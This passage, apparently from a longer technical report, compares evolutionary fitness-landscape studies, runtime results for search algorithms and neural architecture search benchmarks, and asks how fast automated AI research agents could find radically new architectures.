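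About 93% of the variants had an enzyme that barely worked. The landscape had 514 peaks, roughly as many as a completely random landscape would have, and 408 of the peaks were less fit than the unmodified bacterium. This looks like the kind of landscape Wright imagined.

But Papkou and colleagues found that most populations reached a high peak rather than getting stuck on a low one. They simulated a million populations that started from random variants and climbed by single mutations, and 76.5% reached one of the 74 high peaks, usually in five or six steps. In a more realistic simulation, with competing lineages and 100,000 generations, 73.1% did.

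Most populations reach a high peak because uphill paths lead to the high peaks from almost everywhere. A typical high peak can be reached from about 94,000 variants, or 69% of the landscape, and a typical low peak from only 28 variants. *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (Quanta Magazine, 2023) compared the high peaks to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn. All the high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at a key position in the enzyme. Most populations that reached a high peak acquired one of these amino acids first and then improved the rest of the enzyme.

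Most of the failures came from bad starting points. When Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 random variants, 209 variants never led to a high peak, nearly enough to account for all the failures in the first simulation. Populations that settled on a peak rarely escaped it.

Reciprocal sign epistasis, in which two changes are harmful separately but beneficial together, occurred in 12.5% of the mutation pairs, compared with 8% to 22% in other completely measured landscapes. So a landscape can have many small valleys and hundreds of peaks, and most populations can still climb high. *How far can you go?*, a review from May 2026, describes a separate study of the same enzyme in which D'Costa and colleagues found extensive epistasis, but also a highest peak that evolution could reach from most starting sequences.

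Two studies of one enzyme can't establish how typical this is. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review from October 2026, still treats the ruggedness of landscapes as a central question. The 76.5% figure also comes from populations that mostly began with an enzyme that barely worked. Because people have been improving the transformer since 2017, AI researchers who start from it may be more like the populations that had already settled on a peak.

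### Ways around a valley in many dimensions

Fisher's point about dimensions doesn't remove the problem by itself, because extra dimensions don't help much unless the landscape also has some structure. In a completely random landscape with 100 switches, a design beats all 100 of its neighbours with probability 1/101. Peaks are a small share of the 2¹⁰⁰ designs, but there are still about 10²⁸ of them.

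The evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets proposed thinking of fitness landscapes as "holey", meaning that genotypes either work or don't, and smaller differences are ignored. If the working genotypes are scattered at random and each genotype has *n* neighbours, the working ones start to join into one large network once their share exceeds roughly 1/*n*. A population can then travel a long way without passing through a genotype that doesn't work.

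In Papkou and colleagues' landscape, each variant has 27 neighbours, so the threshold is about 4%. The share of variants that work is above that, at 7%. Based on the published counts of links, a working variant has about 18 working neighbours on average, compared with about two if the working variants were scattered at random.

The holey picture treats a design that scores 99 the same as one that scores 100. This is its weakness, because even a 1% disadvantage can matter a great deal, as the worked example showed.

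Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) used computer models of how RNA and proteins fold, and gave each folded shape a random fitness. From almost any shape, they found paths to the fittest shape along which fitness never fell. Many different sequences fold into the same shape, so each shape forms a large plateau that borders many others. The result depends on this redundancy as well as on the number of dimensions.

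Evidence on how much detours matter is mixed. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* examined combinations of all 20 amino acids at four positions in a protein. Populations could get around some valleys by acquiring a mutation and later losing it, as with switch C in the earlier example. Papkou and colleagues found that detours played no major role in their landscape, because direct uphill paths were common. The shortest uphill path to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if every path had been open.

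All of these measurements cover tiny regions, which could bias them in either direction. A variant that is a peak among nine DNA letters might have a better neighbour that differs at a tenth letter, in which case it isn't a dead end. But much better enzymes may exist outside the region, with deep valleys in between.

The number of peaks also depends on what counts as one step. Papkou and colleagues counted a change to one DNA letter as a step. If they had instead counted any replacement of one amino acid, each version of the enzyme would have had 57 neighbours instead of at most 27, and some of the peaks would probably have disappeared.

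### Evolution without harmful mutations

Measured landscapes show where valleys are, but not whether crossing them makes a difference in the long run. To test that, you would prevent every harmful mutation and see whether evolution does worse. Nobody can do this with bacteria, but it can be done in Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Programs earn extra processor time by computing logic functions. The most valuable one, which checks whether two inputs are equal, bit by bit, makes a program run 32 times as fast.

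*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) compared populations with and without harmful mutations. In the long run, populations with harmful mutations became significantly fitter than those without, because some of the mutations were steps across valleys.

*On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010), a dissertation, describes an earlier round of these experiments. Each treatment had 50 populations of up to 10,000 programs, which evolved for about 45,000 generations. The software tested every mutant before adding it to the population. In some treatments it cancelled harmful mutations, which reduced the total number of mutations. In others it replaced them with different random mutations, which kept the total the same but made more of them lethal. Both kinds of treatment ended with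 lower fitness than the controls. This was also true when the software blocked only mutations that reduced fitness by more than 1%, so the effect did not come just from very shallow valleys.

Yet in every one of these treatments, at least one population did as well as the best controls. Paths without any harmful step therefore existed, but most populations didn't find them in the time available. Neutral mutations, which let populations move across plateaus, mattered too. Populations without them partly compensated by using harmful mutations, and populations without either kind did far worse than those that lacked only neutral ones.

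In one lineage, a mutation that made the copying code slightly faster had become very common, but it also made the more valuable equality function difficult or impossible to evolve. The lineage evolved the function only after a harmful mutation replaced the faster code. This resembles the competition that Ochs and Desai modelled, except that here the population undid the small gain.

In a later blog post, Covert called such crossings extremely rare, but wrote that evolution can stall for very long periods without them. When Covert and colleagues substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate, the long-term benefit of harmful mutations shrank or disappeared.

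The mutation rate in the dissertation was 0.005 per instruction per copy, more than 20 million times the rate per DNA letter in *E. coli*. Crossing a valley takes at least two mutations, so it is much easier in Avida than in bacteria, even though bacterial populations are larger. The experiments show that valley crossing can matter for long-term progress, but they provide little evidence of how often it does in nature.

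### The bacteria that began to eat citrate

The best-known sudden innovation in a laboratory population comes from the biologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment. In 1988, he started 12 identical populations of *E. coli* in a liquid that contained a little glucose and about 12 times as many citrate molecules as glucose molecules. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present.

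*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes a population in which bacteria that could use a little citrate appeared just before generation 31,500. Shortly after generation 33,000, bacteria that used citrate much better took over, and the population grew several-fold. Thirty years into the experiment, the other 11 populations still hadn't evolved the ability to use citrate.

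A long wait followed by a sudden rise could come from a valley crossing or from a single extremely rare mutation. Lenski's group had frozen samples along the way, so Blount could restart evolution from different points in the population's history. No citrate user arose from 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain or from 9 trillion cells sampled from the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, though still rarely, so something that happened in between had made the change more likely.

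Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, tested whether the first step had been harmful earlier on. That step was a duplication that put a copy of a citrate-transporter gene next to a DNA sequence that switches it on when oxygen is present. The researchers inserted an equivalent change into strains from different times. It raised fitness by about 1% in the original strain, close to the smallest difference they could detect, and by 2.2% in the strain where it evolved. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains from before the change, and it cut fitness by more than 20% in five of those 11.

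So the first step was probably slightly beneficial from the start. Leon and colleagues conclude that it was outcompeted early on by mutations that improved growth on glucose more. Some later mutations made it harmful, and others made it beneficial again. By then ordinary improvements had slowed, so a lineage with a 2% advantage could survive long enough to improve further. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies an earlier mutation that also helped the first citrate users survive. That mutation was useful in its own right because it improved growth on acetate.

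This makes the citrate case a poor example of valley crossing, because the population didn't need to accept a worse design first. It needed a rare mutation to occur in the right genetic background while competition was weak. The big gain came after the new ability, once further mutations let the cells take up much more citrate. Someone who measured only average fitness would have missed the innovation for more than a thousand generations.

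In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde argue that the wait was long because Lenski chose a strain that lacks a working copy of a key gene, and that all 12 populations would probably have changed quickly with a different strain. If they're right, the wait of 31,500 generations is weak evidence of how rare such innovations are in general. Their objection wouldn't affect the finding that earlier mutations made a difference within this population.

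That kind of dependence isn't unusual. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, a 2024 study of bacteria that had run out of food, found it in more than a third of the places in the genome that mutated repeatedly.

### From genes to designed systems

Some of the reasons enzymes are easy to improve may not apply to AI architectures. Papkou and colleagues partly credit the genetic code, in which a change to one DNA letter often swaps an amino acid for a chemically similar one. A small edit to a neural network's code need not produce a network that behaves similarly. Avida's programs are a closer match because they are code, and valleys did slow their progress. Complete maps of small architecture spaces, which a later section covers, are more direct evidence than either enzymes or Avida.

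A person or an AI agent can also change several parts of a design at once. Covert allowed only one kind of mutation, a change to a single instruction, partly to stop populations from skipping over valleys with double mutations. Designers can also keep working on a design that currently scores worse, whereas the early citrate users had to compete from the first day.

It may be possible to predict where the peaks are without climbing them. According to *How far can you go?*, about 1,400 of Papkou and colleagues' variants are enough to get 90% of the available predictive power. A system that could make such predictions could go straight to a distant design and skip any valley in between. But those variants differ only in the same nine DNA letters. It is probably much harder to use small changes to transformers to predict how a very different architecture would perform.

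The enzyme studies also fix the list of possible changes in advance. They can show how hard it is to find the best combination of known parts, but not how often someone invents a new part, as researchers did when they added attention to recurrent networks. The citrate case is closer to invention, since the bacteria gained an ability their ancestors lacked, but the key step was to switch on a gene they already had.

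## Search algorithms: what carries over from evolution to automated research

A programmer can choose the rule by which a search algorithm keeps or discards variants, whereas bacteria can't choose theirs. Computer scientists compare these rules using runtime analysis. They take an algorithm and a fully known landscape, and prove how many designs the algorithm evaluates, on average, before it first evaluates the best one. Counting evaluations suits automated research, where experiments are usually the main expense.

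In most of these proofs, a design is a row of *n* switches, and the algorithm gets only a score for each design it evaluates. The results show how fast the number of evaluations grows with *n*, often without giving the exact number. If it is "on the order of *n*³", for example, it becomes about eight times as large when *n* doubles.

### Valley length and valley depth

*How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) compares three algorithms that each keep one current design and try to replace it.

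The first is elitist search, which never replaces its current best design with a worse one. In the standard version, a trial flips each switch with probability 1/*n* and keeps the result if it scores at least as well. Most trials flip one switch or none, but a few flip several at once.

The Metropolis algorithm flips one switch at a time. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a loss of Δ points with probability e^(−αΔ). The smaller α is, the more readily it accepts losses.

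The third algorithm, "strong selection, weak mutation", comes from genetics. It models a population in which mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to the whole population (fixes) or dies out before the next appears. It also flips one switch at a time, but it accepts each change with the fixation probability from population genetics, so it accepts some harmful changes and rejects some good ones.

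The test landscape is a path of designs, each a single flip away from the next. Along the path the score falls by *d*₁ points in ℓ₁ equal steps, then rises by *d*₂ points in ℓ₂ equal steps, with *d*₂ larger than *d*₁. Every design off the path scores so badly that none of the algorithms will accept it.

Elitist search never accepts a design inside a fitness valley, so it can cross the valley only in a single leap. If the nearest design that is at least as good lies ℓ* steps away, one trial has to flip exactly those ℓ* switches, each with probability 1/*n*. Crossing therefore takes on the order of *n*^ℓ* trials, regardless of the valley's depth.

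The other two algorithms walk through the valley, and their running time depends on its depth, *d*₁. For Metropolis it is roughly *n* · e^(α*d*₁). The number of downward steps, ℓ₁, drops out because Metropolis accepts each one with probability e^(−α*d*₁/ℓ₁), and multiplying these probabilities over all ℓ₁ steps gives e^(−α*d*₁). Most attempts turn back early because the algorithm accepts every step back up. Oliveto and colleagues treat this as a gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler with one dollar plays an unfavourable game against a richer opponent. The gambler nearly always goes broke, but eventually wins if allowed to restart often enough.

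The genetic model takes time roughly proportional to *n* · e^(2*N*β*d*₁), where *N* is the population size and β is the strength of selection. This is the sequential fixation described earlier, and a larger population again makes it slower. The model leaves out tunnelling because its population almost never contains two types at once.

Applying the rules exactly to a design with 100 switches, with α = 2, gives these average numbers of trials:

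| Valley | Elitist search | Metropolis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps down (2 points), 4 steps up (4 points) | 2.6 trillion | 23,000 |
| Twice as long, with the same fall and rise | 2.4 trillion trillion | 55,000 |
| Twice as deep, with the far peak twice as high | 2.6 trillion | 750,000 |

A valley's length still matters somewhat for the algorithms that walk across it. If the fitness change at each step is very small compared with 1/α, the algorithm accepts uphill and downhill steps at nearly the same rate. A long, gentle valley therefore needs a larger α, which makes its depth matter more. Even with a well-chosen α, the crossing time can grow exponentially with the valley's length, but the base of the exponential is a constant rather than *n*.

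Oliveto and colleagues also studied a landscape with many valleys in a row, each ending higher than it began. The algorithms that accept losses sometimes slip back to an earlier peak, but they move forward more often than back, so the total search time is proportional to the number of valleys. Progress slowed drastically in Guo and colleagues' genetic model because ways out became scarce, whereas in this landscape the next valley is always as easy to cross as the last.

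### Why accepting worse designs often doesn't pay

Each design on this path can move only one step forward or back. Real designs can change in far more ways, and most changes to a good design make it worse. Researchers have therefore also studied landscapes that include every combination of switches.

Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, analysed a landscape shaped like a cliff. A candidate solution is a set of *n* switches, each with a correct setting. The score is the number of correct switches until only *d* are still wrong. Correcting one more makes the score fall sharply. Each further correct switch then adds one point, and when all *n* are correct the score is half a point higher than at the edge of the cliff.

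Elitist search quickly climbs to the edge of the valley, then has to correct the last *d* switches in one trial. Each trial succeeds with probability (1/*n*)^*d* · (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−*d*), so the expected number of trials is on the order of *n*^*d*. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 3, the average is 2.65 million trials, or 73 years at 100 experiments a night. With *d* = 6, it is 2.6 trillion trials, or about 70 million years.

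The standard algorithm is also inefficient at blind search. Only 6% of its trials flip exactly three switches, so it takes about 16 times as many trials as there are triples.

The genetic model does a little better on the cliff because it can accept a design partway across. Paixão and colleagues prove that, for large *d*, it is faster by a factor that grows exponentially with *d*, though this factor is small compared with *n*^*d*.

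*How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues, 2023) proves that Metropolis is slower than simple elitist search on most cliffs, even with the best possible tolerance for losses. The researchers had expected cliffs to suit Metropolis, because it has to accept only one loss before the score rises all the way to the best design.

Metropolis usually goes back up the cliff just after the drop. In one experiment by Doerr and colleagues, designs had 150 switches and the edge of the cliff came when 8 were still wrong. A design just past the edge has 7 wrong switches and 143 correct ones. Correcting any of the 7 raises the score, but so does undoing any of the 143, because that leads back to the top of the cliff. Metropolis accepts all of these changes, so it goes straight back about 95% of the time. In the experiments, it was clearly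 slower than the elitist algorithms at all three tolerances the researchers tried.

Tolerating losses also slows ordinary refinement. Suppose a problem has 100 switches and no fitness valleys, because every correct switch adds a point. Only one switch is still wrong. An algorithm that rejects every loss needs 100 trials on average to correct it. One that accepts a one-point loss one time in 20 needs about 2,600, because it keeps breaking other switches. One that accepts such a loss one time in ten needs about 138,000.

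Doerr and colleagues add that it is hard to generalize from the valleys in the 2017 paper because they are artificial, in effect one-dimensional paths. The cliff result doesn't generalize to all landscapes either, since Metropolis does better on some. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (Wang, Zheng and Doerr, 2021) studies a landscape with many local optima, each only two bit flips from a better solution. Metropolis needs on the order of *n*² trials there, while elitist algorithms of the same simple kind need on the order of *n*³.

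Most researchers who use Metropolis do so because it works well in practice. Doerr and colleagues conclude that theory hasn't yet explained why.

### Other ways across, and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to make larger changes. To cross an expected gap of six switches, an elitist search can flip each switch with probability 6/100 instead of 1/100. This reduces the wait at the six-switch cliff from 2.6 trillion trials to about 7 billion. But the chance of flipping one particular switch and no others falls from about 1 in 270 to 1 in 7,600, so fine-tuning takes 28 times as long. Some algorithms instead vary the size of their changes, either by drawing it at random, with occasional very large changes, or by increasing it only after progress has stalled.

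Crossover is the programmer's version of genetic recombination. Suppose two designs stand at the edge of the three-switch cliff. Each has three switches wrong, and none is wrong in both, so they differ in six switches. A child that takes each of those six from a randomly chosen parent gets them all right one time in 64, compared with one in 2.65 million for mutation. For the six-switch cliff, the chance is one in 4,096. This works only if the search has kept designs with different faults, because a child can't inherit the right setting for a switch that both parents have wrong. Doerr and colleagues say it is unclear how far such successes generalise. Any two settings of these switches are also compatible, whereas a piece of one neural network may not fit into another.

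A search can also improve each new design before evaluating it against the old one. Nguyen and Sudholt (2018), in *Memetic Algorithms Beat Evolutionary Algorithms on the Class of Hurdle Problems*, analysed a landscape of *n* switches with a series of valleys, each *w* switches wide. Plain elitist search needs on the order of *n*^*w* trials. Their algorithm makes a random change, climbs by single flips until no flip helps, and only then compares the result with the old design. It needs on the order of *n*³/*w*² trials. With 100 switches and valleys six wide, ignoring constant factors, that is about 28,000 trials instead of a trillion.

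The reason is that a random change no longer has to cross the whole valley. Flipping the right two switches is enough to reach a point from which climbing leads to the next peak. A wider valley is easier to cross because more pairs of switches will work. Climbing from random starting points doesn't work, because almost no starting point lies near the best design, and the running time becomes exponential in *n*.

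The equivalent in AI research would be to tune a new architecture's hyperparameters before comparing it with a well-tuned transformer. Each candidate then takes many more experiments to evaluate. With 100 switches, just confirming that no single flip helps takes 100 experiments, or a whole night at the pace of Karpathy's loop. The method also depends on the valley's shape, and it gains nothing if tuning a half-finished design mostly turns it back into the old one.

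All these methods still use the score to decide what to keep. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that the score can reward steps that lead away from the goal, a problem researchers call deception. In one test, simulated robots had to reach a goal in a maze. Robots scored on closeness to the goal collected in dead ends near it, because the real route first leads away. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, instead rewards robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. It did significantly better than the score-based method, both in the maze and in a task where two-legged robots learned to walk.

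*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison on harder mazes. In the most deceptive maze, score-based search and random search both failed in all 100 runs. Novelty search succeeded in 48, and a variant that rewards behaviour that differs from the algorithm's predictions succeeded in 67.

Random search failed, so novelty search does more than try things at random. But a robot can end up in only a limited number of places in a maze, so visiting new ones eventually leads to the goal. A neural network can differ from earlier ones in endless useless ways. To use novelty search on architectures, someone would have to define which differences count and train many bad models.

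### Long jumps become rarer

Another possibility is to ignore valleys and try designs far from the current one. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, worked out how often that succeeds. They compare it to travelling in the Alps, where the altitude one metre away is nearly the same as where you stand, but the altitude 50 kilometres away could be anything. After a long enough jump, knowing the old design's score barely helps predict the new one's, so each jump is like drawing a design at random.

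Suppose half of all designs are better than the current one. A jump then succeeds after two tries on average. The new design is equally likely to have any rank among the better ones, so on average half of those, or a quarter of all designs, are better still. The next success takes about four tries, then eight, then sixteen. The waiting time roughly doubles after each success, so the number of successes grows with the logarithm of the number of tries. By this rule, 1,000 tries give about 10 improvements and a million give about 20.

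The rule predicts a few too many improvements because it follows the average case and ignores luck. The exact theory of record-breaking gives about 14 improvements in a million tries. Kauffman and Levin tested the rule on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 100 cities, improvements came at about 0.8 of the predicted rate. In simulated networks of 50 and 100 genes, they came almost exactly as predicted. *Evolution dynamics in terraced NK landscapes* also found that jumps accumulate with the logarithm of time in populations simulated on a standard family of artificial landscapes.

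A larger population doesn't help much. Testing more designs per round brings the first few improvements sooner, but each later one still takes twice as long to find as the one before. Running ten times as many experiments would add only about three improvements in total.

Kauffman and Levin also tried jumps of intermediate length on the travelling salesman problem. Searches that made one change at a time improved quickly at first but stalled after about 60 steps. Searches that made two or three changes at a time kept finding improvements after that, but those that made four were slower, and those that made long jumps were slower still. Kauffman and Levin suggest that a search does better to jump early and refine later, because it loses what it has learned if it keeps jumping away from a good hill.

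A jump can also make new small improvements possible. In *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021), an inversion, a mutation that reverses a stretch of the genome, could set off a burst of them. An AI company that found a new architecture might likewise make quick gains by tuning it, even if the first version was only slightly better than the old design.

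### Matching evolution to automated research

To apply any of this to automated research, it helps to say which quantity in evolution corresponds to which in a research programme. A reasonable set of matches, with their weak points, is:

| Evolution | Automated research | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | Number of separate design lines kept alive | Lines can share results |
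| Mutation rate | Chance that a proposal is the needed change | Agents don't propose at random |
| Valley depth | How much worse a half-finished design scores | People can ignore the score |
| Drift | Luck in small, noisy experiments | One lucky result can be enough |

Population size in automated research is the number of designs kept for agents to build on, not the number of agents or experiments. A thousand agents that all start from the same best design and discard whatever scores worse amount to a population of one with a high mutation rate. They can't tunnel through a fitness valley unless the system keeps a few of the worse designs and lets agents build on them.

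An agent is far more likely than a random mutation to produce a needed change. In the worked genetic example, each needed mutation had a one in a million chance per birth, whereas an agent that chooses sensibly among 100 possible changes has at least a one in 100 chance. Crossing a deep valley depends on the product of two such chances, so the agent's advantage per attempt is up to a hundred million-fold. Bacteria make up for much of this by making more attempts, since a small flask can hold billions of them, while a research loop may run 100 experiments a night.

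Measurement noise acts like genetic drift because it lets some worse designs through. Suppose a half-finished design is truly 0.5% worse than the current one, and scores from single training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5%. If the loop knows the current design's score accurately, the worse design will look better in about 16% of single runs. Averaging nine runs of the worse design cuts that chance to about 0.1%. More careful measurement therefore makes the loop more elitist, much as a larger population weakens drift.

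Noise can help a search cross fitness valleys, but it lets through useless changes as well as promising ones. If the loop records a lucky score as the one to beat, it may also reject real improvements later. In evolution, a harmful mutation puts its lineage at a disadvantage in every generation, so one lucky generation is rarely enough to get the lineage across a valley.

### Where agents can do better than evolution

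An agent can propose several linked changes at once. Let *q* be the chance that one proposal contains the whole right combination. If proposals are independent, finding that combination takes 1/*q* trials on average. About 37% of searches will not have found it after 1/*q* trials, and about 5% will not have found it after 3/*q*.

Here is an illustration with invented knowledge but exact arithmetic. Six particular switches out of 100 have to change together, and nothing less helps.

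| What the proposer knows | Average wait (1/*q*) | At 100 experiments a night |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it flips each switch with probability 1/100 | 2.6 trillion trials | 70 million years |
| Exactly six switches must change | 1.2 billion | 33,000 years |
| The six are among 20 candidates | 38,760 | About a year |
| The six are among 10 candidates | 210 | Two nights |

The valley's depth does not appear in this table because the proposer never tests a half-finished design, but its length still matters. If an agent gets each of *d* parts right with probability *r*, independently, then *q* = *r*^*d*. With six parts and *r* = 0.5, the expected wait is 64 trials. With *r* = 0.1, it is a million. The wait for an informed proposer therefore grows exponentially with the number of linked changes, as in elitist search, but the base is 1/*r* instead of *n*. Whether agents can reach radically different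 architectures this way depends mostly on how close *r* is to 1 for unfamiliar parts.

Agents can also borrow methods from any field, whereas a bacterium can only use the genes around it. A method that somebody has already published and debugged is a part with *r* close to 1. Attention was already in the literature when Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer, so much of the remaining work was finding the right combination. Borrowing lets an agent skip the valleys that other people have crossed, but it doesn't help with a part that nobody has invented.

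A third advantage is prediction. Suppose only one of 1,000 proposals would work, and an agent compares them all on paper and tests the ten that look best. If the working proposal is always among those ten, each experiment is 100 times as likely to succeed as a test of a proposal picked at random. Kauffman and Levin's doubling rule assumes that nothing is known about distant designs before they are tested, and prediction removes that assumption. But a predictor that judges designs by their resemblance to past successes would reject unfamiliar designs first.

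Some algorithms learn such preferences from the scores alone. On the landscape with local optima two flips wide, Wang and colleagues proved that an algorithm cannot beat *n*² if it builds each new design from a single earlier one and treats all switches alike. An algorithm that learns from many past designs which settings tend to do well needs only on the order of *n* log *n*. But in their experiments Metropolis was still the fastest at realistic sizes, because the learning algorithms have a large fixed overhead.

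Finally, people and agents can keep funding a losing branch, whereas selection soon eliminates a lineage in a deep valley. The depth of a valley therefore matters in research only if it makes the funder give up. Choosing which branch to fund is hard. If a branch takes 500 experiments to complete and one in 50 such branches succeeds, a success takes 25,000 experiments on average.

*The Road to VEGAS* (Marmion, Dhaenens and colleagues, 2011) proposes a way to divide trials among equally good designs. The algorithm keeps all of them and runs more trials on those whose neighbours have scored well, while still running some on those it has hardly explored. In tests on artificial landscapes with 64 switches, keeping all the designs and choosing among them deliberately both helped. A research group could divide its budget among architectures in a similar way, although a valley is harder to cross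 than a plateau of equally good designs, because half-finished designs score poorly and the group has reason to abandon them.

### What would make *q* tiny

The product *r*^*d* is small if many parts have to be right together. For a new architecture, these parts include the idea, the training settings and a correct implementation. An agent that has the right idea but a bug in its code will get a bad score and may reject the idea.

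*q* is also tiny if the agent has no useful information from the scores or anywhere else. Wang and colleagues cite the extreme case, a landscape called Needle, where one design scores well and all the others get the same lower score. Any algorithm that learns only from scores has to try about half of all designs on average, which is 2^(*n*−1) designs, or more than 10²⁹ with 100 switches. An agent can do better only with knowledge from outside the scores, such as a theory of why a network fails.

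That knowledge can be wrong. Yoshimura and colleagues found that language models' architecture proposals lean toward familiar patterns. If the right combination is unfamiliar, *q* could be lower for an agent than for blind search, and further proposals from the same model would not be independent tries. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 1 in 50 or zero, where zero means the model will never propose the right combination. After 200 failures, the chance that *q* is zero has risen to about 98%. A long wait is then evidence that the search needs a different model, a different prompt or a person, whereas in the genetic models it didn't change the expected time remaining.

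The test also has to detect the right design when the search produces it. If a short experiment shows the design's advantage only one time in ten, the average wait becomes 10/*q*. If the advantage appears only with longer training or at a larger scale, no number of short experiments will reveal it.

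## Architecture search benchmarks: what complete maps of small design spaces show

How long an automated search takes depends on the shape of its fitness landscape. Nobody knows that shape for neural architectures as a whole, but researchers have mapped a few small regions completely. A neural architecture search (NAS) benchmark is a table that lists every architecture in a small search space, with the score each one reached after training. Filling in the table takes a lot of computation, but once it is done, anyone can look up a score in milliseconds, rerun a search thousands of times and count the local optima.

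### Two complete maps

The two best-known benchmarks cover image classifiers made of convolutions, operations that slide a small filter across an image. Within each benchmark, the networks share the same outer structure and differ only in a small module, called a cell, that repeats many times.

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, allowed cells with up to seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation. After they removed invalid cells and duplicates, 423,000 architectures remained. They trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, about 5 million training runs in all. The task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The work took more than 100 years of computing time, spread over many of Google's TPU chips.

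The second benchmark, *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020), is smaller and more regular. Every cell has six connections, each carrying one of five operations, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Dong and Yang trained all of them on CIFAR-10 and two harder image datasets. Two cells are neighbours if they differ in exactly one operation, so each cell has 24 neighbours. Some cells compute the same function, so only 6,466 designs are distinct.

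More than half of the 423,000 architectures in NAS-Bench-101 classify over 90% of the test images correctly, and the best reaches 94.32%. A cell modelled on ResNet, one of the most successful human designs of the 2010s, reaches 93.12%. The best architecture therefore makes about 17% fewer errors than the ResNet-like one, which is the most that any search of this space could gain over it.

### Plain local search on the complete map

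The simplest way to search such a map is to start from a random architecture, train all its neighbours, move to the best of them, and repeat until no neighbour is better. This method, called local search, is elitist, so any fitness valley stops it. In *Local Search is State of the Art for Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) gave local search and several much more elaborate methods a budget of 300 trained architectures each. Averaged over 200 runs, local search did best on NAS-Bench-101 and on all three image sets of NAS-Bench-201.

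To see why, they started a climb from each of the 15,625 cells in NAS-Bench-201. For comparison, they replaced the real scores with random numbers.

| Scores | Local optima | Starts that reach the best design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training noise averaged out | 21 | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with training noise | 55 | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29 | 58.5% |
| ImageNet-16-120 | 47 | 10.9% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% |

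If scores were random, a cell would outscore all 24 of its neighbours one time in 25, so there would be about 625 local optima. The real landscape has about one-thirtieth as many because similar cells get similar scores.

The region from which climbs lead to the best cell is also large, containing about 7,400 cells on CIFAR-10. Only 5,385 cells differ from the best one in four operations or fewer, so at least 2,000 successful climbs began from cells that differed in five or all six.

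A climb takes a little over 100 training runs, and nearly half of the climbs succeed. By a rough estimate, restarting until one succeeds therefore takes about 250 runs on average, while blind search would need about 7,800. On the random scores, restarted climbs need about as many runs as blind search or more, because there is no pattern to guide the search.

Training noise more than doubles the number of local optima and raises the number of runs needed to find the best cell to somewhat under 2,000. A benchmark stores its scores, so a cell that scored well by chance keeps that score however often the search returns to it. A research loop that retrained its current best design from time to time would avoid some of these false peaks.

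White and colleagues also derived a formula for the number of local optima. If each neighbour of a given design is worse with probability *P*, and the neighbours are independent, a design with *s* neighbours is a local optimum with probability *P*^*s*. If a design is good enough that each neighbour has a 90% chance of being worse, it is a local optimum about 8% of the time with 24 neighbours, and less than one time in a million with 136. This is the same as Fisher's argument about dimensions, though it is weaker if a design's neighbours tend to be good or bad together.

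The number 136 comes from a much larger space called DARTS, which has about 10¹⁸ architectures. The best network local search found there misclassified 3.49% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.29% for random search and 2.68% for the gradient-based method the space was built for. Local search trained only 100 architectures in this run, too few to finish its first step, so it had no chance to get stuck and the result isn't evidence of deep valleys in large spaces. The result does support White and colleagues' conclusion that the benchmarks may be too small to distinguish good search methods from bad ones.

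### Many small bumps

Ying and colleagues measured how quickly accuracy changes across NAS-Bench-101 by taking long random walks through it and comparing cells at different distances. Nearby cells had similar accuracies, but after about six changes the correlation was indistinguishable from noise. About 35% of the space lies within six changes of one of the top designs, so accuracy can often provide some guidance to a search that starts at random.

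Huang and Li (2023), in *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, compared more than 1,500 landscapes. Most of these varied hyperparameters, but they included both NAS benchmarks. Most of the landscapes were fairly smooth, with good settings clustered on a plateau. In NAS-Bench-101 they counted 5,908 local optima among about 359,000 designs, or one in 61. That is many more than in NAS-Bench-201, but fewer than random scores would produce. No cell has more than 29 neighbours, so random scores would make at least one design in 30 a local optimum on average. Neighbouring designs with exactly equal scores were uncommon in most of the space and more common near the best design.

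Two smaller studies give a rougher picture:

- Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi (2020), in *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution*, compared three kinds of change to networks that read handwritten digits. Adding or removing layers gave a more rugged landscape than changing the settings of existing layers or of the training procedure. This fits the idea that structural changes are harder to make one at a time, but the networks were tiny and each walk had only 30 steps.
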